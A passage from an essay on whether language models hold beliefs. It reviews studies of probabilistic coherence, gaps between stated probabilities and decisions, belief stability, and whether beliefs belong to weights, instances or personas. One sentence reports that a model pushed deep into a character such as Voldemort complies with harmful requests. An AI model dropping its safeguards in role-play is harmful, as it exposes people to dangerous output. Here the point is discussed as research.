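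There is good evidence that something like a single degree of belief lies behind the answers. Smolin and Wilder tried using two numbers per case instead of one, and their predictions didn't noticeably improve. If each answer depended directly on the patient's age and test results, with no belief in between, and different prompts made the model respond to different parts of that evidence, one number per case would leave a lot out.

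But a doctor's risk formula also reduces each patient to one number, and nobody thinks the formula has beliefs. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. They also kept only the cases in which they could interpret all 16 of a model's answers. For most models this was nearly every case, but for Llama 3.1 70B in Werewolf it was only 63%, and the excluded cases may have been those where the model's behaviour was least orderly.

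### Do the studies of incoherence disagree?

The findings of several other studies sound much more pessimistic. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured inconsistencies in models' probabilistic beliefs, and Smolin and Wilder cite them for the finding that these beliefs break the rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder also cite a 2025 study by Arka Pal and colleagues, which tested whether models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs and found that the models' confidence and actions didn't match.

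The most detailed comparison of words and decisions comes from Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave models medical cases about heart disease, diabetes, and feverish or crying children. In one conversation, they asked how likely the patient was to have a certain condition. In another, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. If the reported probability p contains everything the model knows about the patient, its decision a should be no further help in predicting who is ill:

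P(ill | p, a) = P(ill | p).

Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for each of 200 patients, and 60 of them are ill, so its reports match the overall rate. But if the model diagnoses the illness in 50 of these patients, and 24 of those 50 (48%) are ill compared with 36 of the other 150 (24%), its decisions contain information that its reports left out.

All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test, but mostly by small margins. Knowing the decision as well as the reported probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 5% or 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and two settings of GPT-5, but by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The model's choices clearly failed to change in line with its reported probabilities in only one combination.

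Yamin and colleagues say that a rational agent that failed the test would have to know more than it says. A less dramatic explanation is that each report is a noisy reading of the belief. If a model's degree of belief is 34%, it may report 30% in one conversation and 40% in another. Its decision is a second noisy reading, so the report and the decision together are more informative than the report alone. Smolin and Wilder combine many answers, which removes much of this noise, and find that a capable model's decisions then usually add little information about the outcome. The two studies are therefore more compatible than their titles suggest.

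Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a model's reported probabilities were consistent with each other. If half of a certain group of patients smoke, and a model gives smokers a 30% chance of heart disease and non-smokers 10%, it should give 20% when it isn't told whether a patient in the group smokes. The models usually departed from this rule substantially more than an ordinary statistical predictor. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

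A system can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, as the ferry example shows. Suppose the chatbot's degree of belief that the ferry will run is 62.5%, but it always adds 7.5 points to the probability of whatever event the question mentions. It then gives a 70% chance that the ferry runs and a 45% chance that the company cancels it, which add up to 115%. Both answers still depend on a single belief, so Smolin and Wilder's method could predict them very well. Breaking the rules of probability is a fault, and a passenger who relied on both numbers could make bad plans, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has no belief about the ferry.

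Where researchers put their questions also matters. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compares probabilities from separate conversations with probabilities from a single one, using three rules:

- The probabilities of mutually exclusive options that cover every possibility must add up to 100%.
- A broad claim can't be less probable than a narrower claim that implies it.
- Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

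Models often broke these rules across conversations, but the stronger ones mostly kept them within a conversation. This may be partly because a model's earlier numbers are in its context, so it can generate later ones that add up with them.

A model can also keep its numbers consistent and still respond badly to new evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that without first reasoning at length, models don't update their probabilities accurately, even in a simple case where a formula gives the right answer. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models follow the theorem more closely. Those models may still be inaccurate, though, and the two papers used different tests.

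Keeling and Street raise a more basic doubt in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024). They think that models plausibly have degrees of confidence but that researchers' methods may not track them, so statements about how confident a model is could generally be false even if it is confident to some degree. Suppose the chatbot's reply about the ferry begins with "Yes" 45% of the time, "Probably" 30%, "Likely" 15% and "No" 10%. We could put its confidence at 45%, the probability of "Yes", or at 90%, the share of replies that predict the ferry will run. If the passenger asked for a number, the chatbot might say 70%.

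Smolin and Wilder avoid part of this problem because they don't identify a belief with the answer to any one prompt. But they use the numbers that models report to fix the scale of z. Their results are therefore better evidence about which of two patients a model thinks is more likely to be ill than about its exact degree of belief, such as 30%, that either is ill.

### Beliefs that give way under pressure

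Two claims can seem equally certain to a model and yet differ in how easily it gives them up. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway. If it also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, its belief about Oslo is more fragile. They define the stability of a belief B as the share of other claims that the model could accept without giving up B:

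γ(B) = (number of claims x in X for which P(B | x) > t) / (number of claims in X).

X contains the other claims that the model doesn't reject, and t is the lowest probability at which it counts as believing something. If a belief's probability stays above t given each of 176 such claims out of 200, its stability is 0.88, which was the typical average for beliefs about which country a city is in. The averages for beliefs about the uses of medicines and the definitions of words were 0.71 and 0.74.

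Dies and colleagues got these probabilities by training probes on the internal states of 12 models, so their measure isn't based on use. They checked it against behaviour by repeatedly challenging the models in conversation. Among beliefs that a model held with similar confidence, the less stable ones changed more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. A chatbot's first answer is therefore an incomplete guide to what it would say after an argument. Some of these "beliefs" may be quite weak, because the probes divide the probability among "true", "false" and "neither", and t can be as low as about a third.

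Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) changed the context itself in an earlier experiment, reported in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They gave 21 models a list of 100 invented statements to treat as true, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and then asked about real facts. The models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted before. Statements from well-known fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, generally had less effect.

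A person who believes that Surat is in India should still believe it after reading a list of sentences about made-up cities. But after 100 such sentences, they might reasonably wonder whether the next question was about the real world. The models could also answer that a statement was neither true nor false, and the experiment counted that answer as giving up the belief. Some of the changed answers may therefore reflect reasonable guesses about what the question meant, not lost beliefs. A follow-up question that explicitly mentioned the real world could help to tell the two apart.

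### The weights, the conversation or the character

If a model's answers are mostly coherent within each conversation but conflict across conversations, whether any speaker has contradicted itself depends on what counts as the speaker. If it is the weights, then one speaker often contradicts itself, but if each conversation has its own speaker, most speakers are coherent and disagree only with one another.

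As Beckmann and Butlin explain, Chalmers gives three reasons against choosing the model itself. A model is an abstract function, it doesn't change during a conversation though its beliefs seem to, and its behaviour in different contexts is too varied to fit one character. He also rejects the hardware, because a server in New York may process a user's first message and one in Texas the second, while both handle many other conversations.

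That leaves the instance, which is the model at work on one conversation, wherever it runs. But a company may switch a conversation from a quick model to one that reasons at length. Chalmers therefore prefers what he calls a thread, a series of instances that handle the same conversation one after another.

Beckmann and Butlin object that a new model inherits the words but not the internal states behind them. When Claude had to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", researchers found that it represented the word "rabbit" before it began the next line. If another model took over after "His hunger", it might plan to end with "habit" instead. On a use-based criterion, this needn't be a change of speaker. That would depend on whether the new model stands by the old one's claims, which a good replacement could do even with a different plan for the poem.

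There is some evidence on how much the choice between weights and instance matters in the experiment where Smolin and Wilder had models reason about the same case several times. For 30 cases in each domain, they calculated

ICC = (variance between branches) / (variance between branches + variance within branches),

where a branch is everything that follows one piece of reasoning. With the typical result of about 0.5, answers to a case that have a standard deviation of 10 points overall have one of about 7 points between branches and another 7 within them. (The ICC alone doesn't tell us whether the total spread is 10 points or 2.)

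Answers from one branch also helped to predict answers from another, though usually not as well as answers from the same branch did. So different instances of a model tend to have similar beliefs about a case, and each instance's reasoning then moves its beliefs in a particular direction.

The third candidate is the persona. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, while the underlying model could play many others. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who says she has thought of an object has one in mind, but a chatbot may not have settled on anything. If we regenerate its final answer, it may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier answers.

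*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses the same game to distinguish two kinds of inconsistency. A chatbot is inconsistent in the ordinary way if it says that its object can fly and later that it can't. In the other kind, its answers are consistent with each other but its preferred object drifts, say from a bat to an owl. The player wouldn't notice, but it would be false that the chatbot had been thinking of a bat all along. A chatbot can avoid this drift by first writing its choice in private notes, as long as it can still read them.

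Beckmann and Butlin argue that a few of the characters models play are more than passing acts. This matters because it would be odd to attribute lasting beliefs to a passing act. They describe an experiment in which Lu and colleagues asked models to play 275 characters and compared the models' internal states. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the differences between those states. The most important dimension ran from characters like the usual assistant, such as teachers and librarians, to characters unlike it, such as ghosts and nomads.

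One conversation gradually led a model to describe itself as conscious. Beckmann and Butlin call this persona Aura, after a name Chalmers proposed. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten, but after they edited only the stored traces of its earlier replies, it called itself a language model ten times out of ten.

They distinguish a persona like this from a shallower role. An assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model that researchers have pushed deeper into the character complies with them. We can apply a similar test to the old sailor. If the passenger says she has to reach a hospital on the mainland tomorrow, and the chatbot stops boasting and tells her to make other plans, the sailor was only a role, and the assistant's estimate is the better guide to what the chatbot believes.

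When a conversation drifts from the assistant to Aura, Beckmann and Butlin think that three descriptions are worth taking seriously:

- There is one mind throughout, whose character changes. This resembles the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality altered after an iron rod went through his brain.
- One mind gives way to another within the conversation. The second mind then begins life with access to the first one's memories, including anything the user has told it.
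- Aura is a single mind that appears in every conversation in which the model adopts that persona, even though none of these conversations has any memory of the others.

They don't choose between them. The last depends on whether personas have real boundaries, and the evidence that they do comes from only a few studies.

### One contradiction or two speakers?

The storm is on its way, and the passenger puts three questions to the ordinary assistant and to the old sailor:

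| Question | Assistant | Sailor |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the 8:15 to run? | 20% | 99% |
| Should I book a room in case it doesn't? | Yes | No |
| Would an even bet that it runs be a good one? | No | Yes |

The six answers contradict each other in every row if we attribute them all to the weights, but not if we attribute each column to a different speaker. The assistant and the sailor disagree about the ferry, but each has a consistent view that fits their advice. Separating the speakers also helps us predict later answers, such as what each would say if the passenger asked whether to pack sandwiches for a long wait.

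Now suppose there is no sailor. The assistant says 20%, and a minute later, with no new information, it says 99%. We could again claim that there were two speakers, one who expects the company to cancel the ferry and one who doesn't. But if we may do this every time, no speaker will ever contradict itself, change its mind or break its word. Attributing beliefs would then be pointless, because a system with beliefs has to be able to get things wrong. The sceptic makes a similar move with quus, adding a clause to the rule for every awkward answer.

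A second speaker therefore has to explain more than the answer that made us introduce it. We should be able to recognise the speaker by something else, such as the system prompt or its answers to other questions, and introducing it should improve our predictions. To test this, we could use half of the questions to divide the answers between speakers, then try to predict the answers to the other half. The sailor would pass. If the assistant said 99% but still advised the passenger to book a room, the supposed second speaker would fail, and the 99% would just be a mistake.

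The same limit applies to conversations. Beckmann and Butlin consider two users who, in separate conversations, give Aura conflicting news about a recent event. If there is only one Aura, it believes both p and not-p. This is less strange than it sounds, because each belief is a reasonable response to what Aura was told in that conversation, much as a person may believe different things at different times. It's natural to attribute such beliefs to the instance, since they depend on its context.

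But if two passengers give the ordinary assistant the same information and it tells one of them 20% and the other 99%, that information doesn't explain the difference. The passengers would have good reason to complain that the chatbot is unreliable, and their complaint would be about something the two instances share, even if we say that each instance had its own opinion.

There may be no single thing to which we should attribute everything a chatbot says. If it says that bats are mammals in nearly every conversation, whatever character it is playing, we lose little by attributing that belief to the model as a whole. Its belief that this passenger has to reach a hospital belongs to one conversation. The meanings of its words usually have to belong to something wider than a persona, because the sailor and assistant personas disagree about the ferry only if they both mean the same thing by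 "ferry".
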